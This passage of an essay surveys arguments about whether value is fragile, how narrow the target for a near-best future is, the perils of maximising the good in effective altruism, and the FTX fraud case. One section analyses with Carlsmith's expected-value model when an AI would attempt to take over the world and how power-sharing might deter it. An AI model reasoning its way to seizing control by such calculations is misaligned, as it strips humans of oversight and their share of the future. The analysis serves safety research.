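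It may be enough to agree about the large questions. In a discussion of Soares's *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a commenter expected a lot of convergence on whether slavery is bad and less on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla. The disagreement about ice cream does no harm, because people can choose their own. This seems right for those two examples, but the hard cases are in between, such as whether a life inside a simulation is a good life, or whether to fill empty galaxies with people. These questions matter enormously, and a choice about the galaxies affects everyone who cares how they are used.

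Carlsmith calls convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". People share genes, bodies and much of their upbringing, but nobody has shown that this is enough to make their values converge. He also points out that much of what people want is for themselves, their families or their communities. Two complete egoists could reason in the same way and still want opposite things, because each wants the resources for themselves.

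### Modest wants, concern for others, and rules

Other people's power is less frightening if they care, even slightly, about what one wants. Carlsmith calls this "niceness". An agent is nice to somebody if it gives some weight, for its own sake, to how things go by that person's standards. The two sets of values are then connected, so optimising for the agent's values also promotes the other person's. A LessWrong reader made a similar point in statistical terms, remarking that the tails of two distributions don't diverge "when they're tied together".

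How much a little niceness achieves depends on how much the other person wants. Suppose Anna controls ten billion galaxies and values each one she keeps at one point. She also values Ben's complete satisfaction at 10,000 points, a millionth of the value of all her galaxies.

- If a single galaxy would make Ben 99% satisfied, giving it to him costs Anna 1 point and gains her 9,900. She gives it to him.
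- If Ben's satisfaction is proportional to the number of galaxies he has, one galaxy is worth only a millionth of a point to Anna. She keeps them all.

So mild concern could be enough for someone with modest wants and useless to someone with unlimited ones. Anna also has to understand what Ben wants rather than substitute her own idea of what is good for him. That could be hard in a world so strange that Ben himself has no settled view about it.

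People can sometimes reach a good result without caring about each other. Another LessWrong reader imagined a world in which everyone wants lots of tasty food and is indifferent to whether anyone else starves. Each person is as indifferent to the others as a paperclip maximiser would be, yet they would all support building an AI that feeds everybody. This works because feeding everyone takes few resources and each person can eat only so much. If each of them wanted every galaxy, they could at best agree on how to split the galaxies.

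If modest wants protect humans from one another, though, they might also protect humans from AIs. Carlsmith asks whether developers could give an AI values that are just as easy to satisfy. Anyone who defends the original argument by appealing to human moderation has to explain why developers couldn't do this.

The claim about extreme optimisation is also open to doubt. On the usual account, a superintelligence with any desires will optimise extremely hard because it is so capable. Carlsmith thinks desires may vary in other ways. The paperclip maximiser has a single goal, always wants more resources, and cares equally about all times. Each of these is a further assumption. A real agent might care mostly about the next few months, get nearly everything it wants from a small share of the universe, or have rules as well as goals. Someone who won't steal, even to prevent two other thefts, is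 hard to describe as maximising a score over outcomes. Carlsmith doubts that arguments about consistency show that all sophisticated agents will become maximisers.

A reader who replied to the January essay applied a similar thought to humans, suggesting that people's moral theories may be mostly explanations they invent for intuitions they largely share. People give very different answers when surveyed about whether to endanger one life to save ten, but the reader suspected that leaders who regularly faced such choices would behave more alike. A person who gained enormous power might then change their theory when it led somewhere repellent, rather than follow it to the end. This is plausible for people who notice in time, but it is a guess about psychology, and some rulers have followed their theories a long way.

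### Many powers, none of them yours

Many people feel that value is much less fragile if power stays divided. Carlsmith shares some of this intuition but has trouble finding a good argument for it. The difficult case is a future in which you have no power and the many agents who do have it don't share your values.

The agents might divide up the universe and each optimise its own portion. If a paperclip maximiser's universe is worthless to you, then a universe split between paperclips, staples and drawing pins is worthless too. Or the agents might bargain until they behave like one agent with a merged utility function, as Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to do. That agent's values would also differ from yours. Carlsmith regards both scenarios as predictions that need their own evidence, but if either is accurate, dividing power among the agents doesn't help.

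Even among many agents, none is likely to have the right values if only a narrow range of values is right. If 1,000 independent agents each have a one-in-a-million chance of having your values, the chance that at least one does is about 0.1%. Whether the agents have complicated values makes little difference, because only a tiny fraction of complicated value systems are like yours.

Carlsmith considers two other possibilities. The first is that rivals might stop each agent from getting the last few per cent of what it wants, which could be where the most extreme optimisation happens. But he can't think of a convincing example, and an agent with rivals still tries to do as well as it can. The second is that something healthier might come from agents with different values "rubbing up against each other", as species do in an ecosystem. He thinks this is worth exploring, though it isn't obvious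 why the result would be better by the standards of someone who had no part in it.

Readers of the August essay tried to fill the gap. One suggested that agents who have to live together reward considerate behaviour in others, so competition pushes them towards values most people would recognise. Having several viewpoints also makes it less likely that everyone overlooks the same important thing. Another imagined a completely selfish person facing the rest of humanity, which is billions of times more powerful and has quite different aims. Humanity could easily take everything this person owns, but generally doesn't because of laws, moral norms and respect for others. The reader hoped misaligned AIs would treat humans the same way.

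These replies are encouraging about power divided as it usually is, but they partly change the case. The selfish individual has some power, because they have legal rights and can use their own property. And considerate behaviour is useful towards those who can return it. On Carlsmith's account, Yudkowsky expects AIs to cooperate quite well with one another but leave humans out, because humans will have nothing to trade and no way to defend themselves.

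A commenter on the January essay argued that if adding agents with different values were bad for everyone else, population growth would be bad too, since each new person reduces everyone else's relative power. Yet few people would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion, because larger populations produce more trade and technology. The commenter was also unworried about adding billions of AIs of roughly human ability, if they were part of human culture and not inclined to fight as a bloc.

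Another commenter replied that the example depends on people caring about each other. Perhaps one person in a hundred is a sociopath who cheats whenever it benefits them, the commenter said, and adding only sociopaths to a population would be a disaster. The first commenter cited Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher and baker, not their benevolence, and argued that selfish people also have reasons to obey the law. The two were partly discussing different situations. Different values are clearly compatible with prosperity in ordinary life, where nobody can seize everything and most people have something to trade. The fragility argument is about what happens when those conditions end.

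### What does an AI gain by taking over?

Yudkowsky's original argument is about what an AI would do with the world once it had control. In the August essay, Carlsmith asks whether the AI's values would lead it to try to take control at all. Fragility matters here too, because if humans would find an AI's ideal future worthless, the AI may feel the same about a future run by humans with superintelligent help.

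Carlsmith's analysis has five parts: how satisfied the AI would be without a takeover, how much it would value having taken over, how much it objects to the steps along the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad it thinks failure would be. Leaving aside any objection to the steps, the AI has reason to try if

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *W* the value of a successful takeover, *F* the value of a failed one and *B* the value of the best peaceful alternative, all by the AI's standards. With *W* at 100 and *F* at 0, the AI needs a chance of success above *B*%. So an AI that rates the human future at 50 would need better than even odds, while one that rates it at 1 would gamble on anything above 1%. Fragility makes *B* small, which gives the AI a reason to take desperate risks.

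But if takeover is easy enough, the argument doesn't depend on value being fragile. An AI that expected to get 99% of what it wanted from a human-run future would still gain by taking over if success were practically certain. With so many ways to take over, it could probably find one it didn't object to. Carlsmith observes that this reasoning seems to apply even to a very virtuous AI, which might take over lawfully and gently to do a little more good.

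Carlsmith finds the same assumption in Yudkowsky's account of success. Yudkowsky describes two approaches, a corrigible AI and a "Sovereign", which wants exactly what humans would want on reflection and can therefore optimise all the galaxies without letting anyone stop it. Building a Sovereign would solve the fragility problem, but the AI would still be a benevolent dictator. In this picture a superintelligence runs the world whether or not the fragility problem is solved, and fragility determines only whether humans like the result. Carlsmith questions this assumption. He suggests that a virtuous AI might refuse to take over because it cared about fairness, legitimacy and pluralism for their own sake.

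When takeover is difficult, other considerations can outweigh a low opinion of the human future. If the AI in the example above rated failure at −100, it would need a chance of success above 50% to make trying worthwhile, even with *B* at 1. If success required fifty AIs with different values to cooperate and then share the world equally, each might value the result at only 2. With *F* back at 0, each would again need a chance above 50%. An AI that wants to complete its present task well, or to keep certain rules, has further reasons not to try. It may also not care about what happens as far ahead as the time when humans could start optimising galaxies. Carlsmith admits that it feels strange to imagine AIs reasoning so philosophically about fragility, but he expects clever enough agents to recognise that value is fragile, if it is.

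### Sharing power

People can influence some of these quantities. If humans committed to giving AIs a reasonable share of the future, the AIs would have less to gain from a fight. In the example, a share that raised *B* from 1 to 40 would mean an AI needed a 40% chance of success, rather than 1%. The effect depends heavily on whether the AI believes the promise. If it thought humans had only a 50% chance of keeping their word, *B* would be about 20. A small share would satisfy an AI with modest wants, but one that always wanted more might not settle for any share that humans could accept.

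Carlsmith's proposal doesn't depend on humans caring about AIs, since institutions and binding commitments could give the AIs similar assurance. It also doesn't depend on value being fragile. Anyone, human or AI, who expects a rival to gain overwhelming power will worry about being exploited or excluded, and that fear can cause conflict. People already face this problem with one another and have partly solved it. A large part of the proposal is unfinished, because Carlsmith doesn't work out what such commitments should contain or how to weigh their drawbacks.

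In the January essay, Carlsmith suggests that much of the alignment problem is about the balance of power. Humans have never had a common utility function. They live together partly through shared norms and partly through laws, checks and balances and other limits on what anyone can do, so they never have to find out what their neighbours would do as all-powerful rulers. It may therefore be a mistake to judge an AI or another person by whether one would like the universe they would create if nothing could stop them, a test that almost nobody could be sure of passing.

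He warns against taking too much comfort from this. Advanced AI could upset the existing balance, and a world divided among many agents who are all indifferent to humans would probably still go badly for humans. Those who want a good future need enough power to protect it, though they don't need to rule everyone else. The promise of a fair share also works only while something deters a takeover. An AI that was certain to win would still have a reason to take the last 1%, unless it cared about keeping its side of the bargain.

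## How narrow is the target for a near-best future?

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that even a free, rich and peaceful civilisation would probably miss most of the value within its reach unless somebody deliberately tried to work out what was best and bring it about. Their argument resembles Yudkowsky's, but it doesn't depend on an AI having the wrong goals.

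They compare every future with a "best feasible" one, at the 99.99th percentile of how well humanity's future could go. That future scores 1 and near-term extinction scores 0. A near-best future, or "eutopia", scores at least 0.9, and a mostly-great future at least 0.5. As before, the scores reflect which gambles between the best feasible future and extinction would be worth taking.

Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask what share of likely futures would be mostly great if humanity survived but tried no harder than it does today to promote the best outcome. They call a moral view "fussy" if it implies that very few of these futures would be mostly great, say under 1%, and "easygoing" if it implies that many would.

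### A happy world that misses most of its value

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, use a "common-sense utopia" as their test case. In it, a hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their intuitions strongly favour a guarantee of this world over a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction, but they conclude that the intuition is mistaken.

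Moorhouse and MacAskill argue partly from history. Since farming began, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments, and even the victims often didn't see that these were wrong. They think the present is no exception, because the suffering of tens of billions of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Religious conservatives, opponents of abortion, environmentalists and socialists each see a different grave fault in the modern world. This is good evidence that serious moral errors are common and easy to miss, but weaker evidence that a single error could destroy most of a future's value.

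Wealth and freedom would also leave several large questions open:

- If people own digital minds as they own software today, most of the beings in existence may live far worse than they could. If digital minds get the vote, they may soon outnumber everybody else, and anything distinctively valuable about human aims could disappear.
- A civilisation full of machines in a state of bliss loses almost everything if friendship and knowledge matter for their own sake. A civilisation full of friendship and knowledge wastes most of its resources if only bliss matters.
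- If total wellbeing is what counts, a small population of superb lives misses nearly all the value that a vast population could have had. On some rival views, the vast population is the mistake.
- Settlers could claim distant stars first come, first served, share them out equally, or leave them as a nature reserve. Some moral view is likely to regard each choice as a catastrophe.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that there is often no safe option that most reasonable views would accept, though they don't say which answers are right. They also argue that the inhabitants of a mediocre world might never notice anything missing. People could even engineer themselves and their children to be content with it.

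### Five factors multiplied together

Moorhouse and MacAskill model the future's value as the product of several factors to show how a single flaw could remove most of that value. Each factor independently gets a score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely. With five factors, each averaging one half, the mean value is (½)⁵, or about 0.03. Half of all futures score below 0.01, three quarters score below 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores above 0.48.

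They treat 0.48, the 99.9th percentile, as the best feasible future here, although they define it elsewhere as the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64 in this model. About 1.5% of futures are mostly great when measured against 0.48, which is just over their suggested threshold for a fussy view, compared with about 0.6% when measured against 0.64.

Much more depends on how the factors relate to one another. In this table, each version of the model uses its own 99.99th percentile as the best feasible future:

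| Five factors, each between 0 and 1 | Mean value | Futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and multiplied | 0.03 | 0.6% |
| All equal and multiplied | 0.17 | 13% |
| Independent and averaged | 0.50 | 62% |

Multiplying means that a high score on one factor can't make up for a low score on another. This is natural for quantity and quality, such as the number of lives and how good each one is, but less so for variety and equality, which many people would count as separate goods. (In the earlier example of four goods, omitting one removed 13% of the value under one rule and all of it under another.) Moorhouse and MacAskill offer the analogy of somebody whose life goes well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. Such a life may well be closer to the median life than to the best. But few people would value it at only a few per cent of the best life, as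 the model would imply if the score for health were that low.

A civilisation has to do well on all five factors, and independence means that success on one doesn't make success on the others more likely. But a society that thought hard about digital minds would probably think hard about population ethics too. MacAskill relies on this kind of link in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, where he suggests putting responsible people in charge because their decisions would affect many factors at once. If the factors rise and fall together, the expected value of the future is higher even though the average score on each factor stays the same, as the first two rows of the table show.

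Drawing the scores evenly is also an assumption about how well people will do. If each score fell evenly between 0.8 and 1, the mean value would be 0.59. So the model explains how a narrow target could arise, but its numbers are not a forecast.

### Which moral views are easygoing?

In their other argument, which doesn't use the product model, Moorhouse and MacAskill sort moral views by how the greatest achievable value grows with the resources a civilisation controls. They consider only views that can rank any two gambles and obey the standard axioms of expected utility.

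On a linear view, such as classical utilitarianism, twice as many well-used galaxies are twice as good. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Using every galaxy would not be enough either, because some arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit of resources, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect it to beat nearly all the others by a wide margin. They point to people who describe moments of ecstasy as worth years of ordinary life, and to a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. This is thin evidence about the best use of a galaxy, but possible minds vary far more than human ones, so the gap between the best experiences and ordinary ones could be much larger than any human has felt.

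A linear view also ranks a gamble with a 0.001% chance of the best feasible future, and extinction otherwise, far above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone could accept this ranking and still hold that it is wrong to take such gambles. One way to avoid the ranking is to set an upper limit on value, so that each extra galaxy adds less than the last.

If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, this hardly helps. The universe is probably enormous and home to many other civilisations, so humanity can change the total only slightly. A smooth curve is nearly straight over such a small change, so the view is linear in practice. For example, if other civilisations have already supplied a million units of good and humanity can supply one, humanity's second half-unit will count for almost exactly as much as its first.

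The ceiling could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. If it is low enough, a single star system of happy lives might get halfway to it. The answer then depends on how the view combines good things, such as flourishing lives, with bad ones, such as lives of suffering.

Suppose that *x* star systems' worth of good has a value of 1 − 2^(−*x*), so that one system is worth 0.5 and ten are worth 0.999. The same amount of bad has the same value with a minus sign. Now suppose humanity spreads to all 10²² stars it can reach, and one of those star systems turns out as bad as each of the others is good.

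- If the view values goods and bads separately and then adds the results, the future is worth 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. With two bad systems it is worth 0.25, and with ten it is worth about 0.001, which is barely better than extinction.
- If the view subtracts the bads from the goods first and then applies the curve, the future is worth almost exactly 1 in all three cases.

Under separate addition, one bad system in 10²² does so much damage because the value of good things has already reached its limit, while the first bad thing counts in full. The damage would be even greater if the disvalue of bad things had no limit, or if bad things weighed more than good ones.

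The same arithmetic also weakens the case for a narrow target. A civilisation of ten star systems that put 1% of its resources to bad use would score about 0.93, which is near-best. Separate addition therefore makes the target very narrow for a civilisation that spreads everywhere, but fairly wide for one that stays small.

That leaves views with a low ceiling on humanity's contribution that subtract bads from goods first. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that these are easygoing, but they find them implausible for several reasons:

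- Vast amounts of good and bad could almost cancel out, and one additional happy star system would then turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one.
- A view concerned only with humanity's contribution can prefer one option even when another gives better odds of a good universe at every level of goodness.
- If there is no limit to how bad things can get, a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of a near-best one, so the view may favour extinction.

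Commenting on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, OscarD suggested multiplying average welfare by a function that levels off as population grows. Adding one happy star system to a vast civilisation would then change very little, which removes the cancelling-out problem. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the simplest version of this idea, and that the other problems remain.

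The easygoing views are a small part of the classification, but that is little evidence of how likely they are to be true. Many people who have never studied population ethics probably hold something close to one of them. The other views have repugnant consequences too, including the 0.001% gamble, and MacAskill and Moorhouse mention theorems showing that no theory of population ethics can satisfy every principle that seems obvious. A reader who finds the gamble harder to accept than the objections to easygoing views could reasonably conclude that the target is wide.

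MacAskill has since proposed a new view in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that came out of his work with Christian Tarsney. According to Forethought's newsletter, part of the motivation is that almost all existing impartial views imply that the ideal future repeats one optimal life through endless galaxies. Yudkowsky expected much the same of a mind without boredom. On the new view, further copies of the same kind of life add less and less value. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* compares this to lighting up a map of possible experiences, and criticises MacAskill for calibrating the map against intuitions that he and his collaborators already hold. The new view might not make the target much wider, since lighting up most of the map would still take an immense variety of lives.

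### Far from the best, but not worthless

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky predicted a future with almost nothing of worth in it. Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim is weaker, because a future can be wonderful and still score close to zero on their scale. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warned that describing a future as worth 0.00001 of the best makes it sound barren, even though its joy, freedom and discovery would be real and could far exceed everything people have enjoyed so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill have therefore shown at most that a great deal of value is at stake beyond a common-sense utopia.

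This still matters a lot to anyone who sets priorities by expected value. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century and that, if it does, the future will be 10% as good as it could be. Removing all risk to survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future ideal would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. But nobody can do either, and MacAskill considers it much less clear how to improve the future than how to protect it. He calls this the strongest argument against his position. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* doubted that the answers would change what anyone does now, since people would want to solve AI alignment first regardless.

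In a comment on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, Carl Shulman argued that the product model undermines the priority they draw from it. If value is the product of a great many factors, people who fix one of them will still get the others wrong. They might raise the future from 10⁻¹⁰ of the best to 10⁻⁹, a tenfold improvement that is still almost nothing on this scale. Far more is at stake if civilisation would get things right without their help, so it may be better to prevent a disaster that would stop it from doing so.

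MacAskill replied that the objection works for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five, and that people could concentrate on worlds that already have all but one factor right. He also agreed that if future people are likely to converge on good values, there is more to gain by protecting that process. The practical advice therefore depends heavily on the number of factors, and nobody has a principled way to count them.

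Another critic, in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's “Better Futures”*, objected that factors between 0 and 1 exclude futures worse than extinction, such as one that spreads suffering wildlife across the universe. If such futures are possible, more power for humanity might do harm. Moorhouse answered a similar point in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, explaining that he and MacAskill didn't think negative futures were very unlikely but left them out to keep the argument focused. It is hard to add them to the model, because multiplying two negative factors would give a future positive value.

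### Somebody has to aim

If the target is narrow, it seems somebody must aim at it. But the arguments about proxies and extreme optimisation suggest that anyone who aims very hard with a slightly wrong idea of the target could do enormous damage. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss who might aim, and how. They begin by observing that a narrow target can be easy to hit on purpose. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them.

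They doubt that most people will come to agree on what is best and then pursue it. People now agree about health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any goal, and this agreement will matter less once everyone has plenty. If there are no objective moral facts, they see little reason to expect people with different starting points to settle on the same precise values. If there are such facts, the truth may strike most people as so alien that they refuse to act on it.

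They also think it would be an extraordinary coincidence if a civilisation reached a near-best future without anyone trying to. Someone who buys books to be well read will end up with fewer than someone who wants to own as many as possible. Similarly, people who value knowledge or the spread of life only as a means to something else will probably produce less of it than people who value it for its own sake.

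Their main hope is that a minority will care about what is best and will trade with everyone else. Suppose that most people want a common-sense utopia and a few are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. The groups don't have to agree about values for this bargain to work, but one side has to want little. Two groups with linear views about different things may find no such deal. Threats could also ruin the outcome, for example if a group indifferent to animals threatened to mistreat them unless others paid. And if only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them has the right values to promote through trade.

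In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised his estimate to between 5% and 10% because of the arguments about convergence and trade.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a calculation to answer the argument that the best plan is to seize as much power as possible, since nobody else will aim at quite the right thing. Suppose you hold a billionth of the world's power, nobody else's values will ever match yours, and the future is on course for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you controlled everything. If you spent your life multiplying your power by 100, you might raise that fraction to a millionth.

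Suppose instead that humans, aliens and AIs would often converge on the same values under good conditions. With an 80% chance of survival and a future 10% as good as it could be, you could gain just as much by raising the chance of survival by a thousandth of a percentage point. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a dedicated person can do better than that. They therefore recommend acting mainly as if convergence is possible, in which case the most useful work doesn't involve seeking power.

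The calculation works for an ordinary person, but they make an exception for anyone who could multiply their own power enormously, such as a would-be dictator or whoever controls the first superhuman AI. These are the people whose mistaken ideals would do the most harm, so the case against their maximising needs a different argument. MacAskill provides part of one in *Better Futures*, where he denies that anyone should always maximise the good regardless of the means.

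A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked why people should aim for a target they will probably miss instead of steadily improving on the present. Moorhouse answered that people don't have to take whichever action makes a great future most likely. He treats that aim as a rule of thumb for finding actions with high expected value, and he doesn't claim that the action with the highest expected value is always right. He hopes that aiming for a great future and improving an ordinary one will require similar actions, since concentrated power looks bad for both. The reader then cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the ideal. In those cases people would have to choose between the two, and Moorhouse's answer doesn't explain how.

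### Viatopia

MacAskill proposes aiming for a nearer goal, which he calls viatopia in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). It is a halfway stage at which society is already on track for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future will look like. Similarly, a teenager with no career in mind can still see that a good education keeps options open.

He contrasts this with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims for it. Past utopias often look dystopian to later generations, and he expects the same of any that people design today. He also thinks it isn't enough to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, because the arrival of superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once and people would need a way to rank them. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and the ability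 to avoid war. He adds that many futures should remain possible, that people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and that better arguments should tend to win.

This eases the tension, because a group that disagrees about the ideal future can still agree to keep its options open and correct its mistakes. MacAskill gives a further reason for optimism in *How to Make the Future Better*. He argues that a good enough way of reflecting on morality is probably a much broader target than a good enough set of values, because a slightly wrong method may correct itself, while slightly wrong values will tend to preserve themselves.

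But Moorhouse and MacAskill's own arguments count against this to some extent. Their list of possible moral catastrophes includes choosing the wrong way to reflect. They also argue that, if there are no objective moral facts, people who reflect in different ways will reach different conclusions. If so, there may be no single near-best future for a viatopia to be on track for, and people with different standards may disagree about whether a method is correcting itself or drifting.

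Keeping options open is also a proxy, and people could pursue it too hard. A society that never made an irreversible decision would never settle a distant galaxy, for example. MacAskill wants viatopia's institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, but institutions that strong would be hard to change if their founders had made a mistake. One reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested pursuing viatopia "all the way down", so that a society would never treat any answer about how to live as final. That would guard against locking in an error, but on a linear view it could lose a great deal of value, because most of the value lies in eventually committing nearly all resources to whatever is best.

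## Why might the aim of doing the most good be dangerous?

A society that committed nearly all its resources to one idea of the best would need to be very sure of that idea. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky applies the same caution to people alive today. He had long thought that critics of effective altruism should focus on how the community behaved, because its central idea was obviously sound. By September 2022 he had come to think that "do the most good possible" was still an important idea, but a perilous one if people took it too far.

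The argument goes roughly like this:

1. To maximise something is to put everything else aside for it.
2. That is a terrible idea for anyone who isn't really sure of having picked the right thing, because whatever they put aside may matter in ways they don't see.
3. Effective altruism asks people to maximise the good, which its members can't reliably define or measure and disagree about a great deal.
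4. So anyone who follows the idea without limits will probably damage things that matter.
5. A movement that spreads the idea therefore keeps tempting its members into harm, and the idea itself gives them too little guidance on how to avoid it.

Karnofsky says he is sharing intuitions rather than making a thorough case, and the first two steps need some qualification. The first step applies in full only to people who try to maximise with their whole lives. MacAskill's definition also allows people to maximise with only the share of their income that they donate, and these people give up only less effective donations.

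In practice, people can find it hard to limit the idea to part of their lives. Nielsen quotes Nick Cammarata, a former effective altruist, who in early 2016 automatically converted the price of a dinner into a fraction of a life he could have saved by donating the money. Most of the effective altruists he told about this thought it reasonable. Julia Wise once decided it would be immoral to have children because they would take too much of her time and money. The decision made her miserable and she reversed it. She suspects that being satisfied with her life makes her more useful to the world, so she can justify even the reversal in terms of doing good.

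The same way of thinking has also led to remarkable generosity. Nielsen describes Zell Kravinsky, an investor who gave away almost all of his $45 million fortune and then donated a kidney to a stranger. Kravinsky had read that the operation carried a 1 in 4,000 risk of death, and reasoned that refusing would mean valuing his own life at 4,000 times the stranger's. Discouraging this kind of reasoning altogether would prevent some of the best acts it leads to, as well as the worst.

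The second step depends on how much the neglected things are damaged and whether anything can replace them, as in the example of the four goods. Trust is probably hard to replace. A person who lies only when it does enough good gives everyone a reason to doubt them the rest of the time.

### The movement Karnofsky feared

Karnofsky writes that if effective altruists embraced the movement's central idea without reservation, they would split into hostile factions. Some of them think the long-run future is better the more people it contains, while others think something close to the opposite. If both groups maximised, an effective altruist who met a stranger from the movement could usually expect that person to be working against them.

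Trying to do the most good could also encourage dishonesty. Many effective altruists' best guess about the good is roughly utilitarian. Karnofsky thinks it's unclear whether utilitarianism tells people to keep a promise when breaking it would free them for more useful work, or to be honest when a misleading appeal would raise more money for a good charity. He thinks that if 80% of the movement's utilitarians concluded that utilitarianism favours honesty and 20% concluded that it doesn't, the community would be unusually dishonest.

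A simple calculation supports Karnofsky's argument. If 20% of members will deceive others when they think it worthwhile, a randomly chosen team of five has a 67% chance of including at least one deceiver. If 2% will, the chance is about 10%. In the first community, honest members would have to check one another's claims constantly. Karnofsky also suggests that bad behaviour by a fifth of the members could change the incentives for everyone else, so some might stop being honest because honesty no longer benefited them.

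Karnofsky also worries about character. Someone who tried to derive every action from a formula would be at high risk of being a bad friend, unwilling to do anything difficult or inconvenient for a person in need. They might also become a narrow thinker, uninterested in subjects that don't bear on the formula. People rely on many rules of thumb to behave decently, and he doubts that any single objective and method for calculating it would reproduce them all.

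He thought the movement had mostly avoided these harms, in the sense that they seemed no more common than in similar communities. He gave no data for this. His explanation was that most effective altruists are reasonable people with a mixture of values, who write in a much more one-sided way than they live. They typically take a job at an organisation with an unusual goal but ordinary methods, donate more than most people, perhaps give up meat, and otherwise behave as they would have anyway. (Maximisers have another reply, that correct maximising would avoid the harms too.)

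Karnofsky therefore credited the members' good sense, which might not last as the movement grew. He was already nervous about circles where people seemed to show off how little moderation they accepted.

Arden Koehler, who worked at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and posts as Ardenlk, replied that the stronger pressure on effective altruists is towards moderation. In Koehler's view, they want other people to like them, and most grew up with common-sense morality and want a normal life. They also worry about embarrassing the movement, and about being badly wrong in a way that seems less excusable because nobody else made the same mistake. Koehler thought the pressures towards extremes were fewer and weaker, and listed the wish to seem hardcore or interesting and the movement's appeal to people who follow arguments wherever they lead. Koehler wanted members to guard against bad maximising,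 but also to remember what is valuable about maximising when everything around them encourages compromise. Koehler also suggested that being unsure what the good is may itself protect people.

This account is convincing for the typical member, but the main danger comes from the exceptions. If 9,990 out of 10,000 effective altruists were more moderate than they should be and the other ten were reckless, the harm would depend on how much money and power those ten had. Several of Koehler's pressures also weaken as someone gets richer, since a billionaire, for example, doesn't have to worry much about seeming strange.

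### FTX

Ten weeks after Karnofsky's post, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its co-founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known effective altruist in business. MacAskill had met Bankman-Fried, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and had told him about "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. Bankman-Fried became a trader, gave away a large share of his salary, and worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism. He co-founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017, with help from others in the movement, and FTX in 2019. In February 2022 he and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund, with MacAskill as one of its advisers. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year.

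Customers deposited money with FTX on the understanding that it would stay there, but Bankman-Fried secretly moved billions of dollars of it to Alameda. According to Neumeister's Associated Press report *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026), customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

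His attempts to overturn his conviction have failed so far. Kaplan rejected a motion for a new trial in April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge*, 2026). On 12 June a federal appeals court upheld the conviction and an order to forfeit $11 billion. Bankman-Fried has asked President Trump for a pardon, but Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a White House spokesperson considered his chances slight. On 10 September he asked the Supreme Court to review the case, and the government had until 16 November to respond, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026).

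Bankman-Fried's main argument on appeal was that Kaplan should have let him show that his investments were sound and that everyone would eventually be repaid. There is some truth in this. Molly White, who writes a newsletter critical of the cryptocurrency industry, notes that some of FTX's investments, especially one in the AI company Anthropic, did well after the collapse and substantially helped to repay customers. But the appeals court decided that this made no difference, because customers were "defrauded as soon as Bankman-Fried transferred their money", as quoted in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), however strongly he believed he might return it.

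The court was applying the law of fraud, but its reasoning also illustrates Karnofsky's worry about promises. The law treats the deception as a wrong in itself, whereas somebody who judges an action only by its outcome might think that taking customers' deposits does no harm as long as the money comes back. At the sentencing, Kaplan compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas, wins, and expects a shorter sentence for paying it back.

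### Double or nothing

In March 2022, eight months before FTX collapsed, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Bankman-Fried for a podcast and offered him an imaginary bet. There was a 51% chance that a second Earth would appear somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything would disappear. Cowen asked whether he would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

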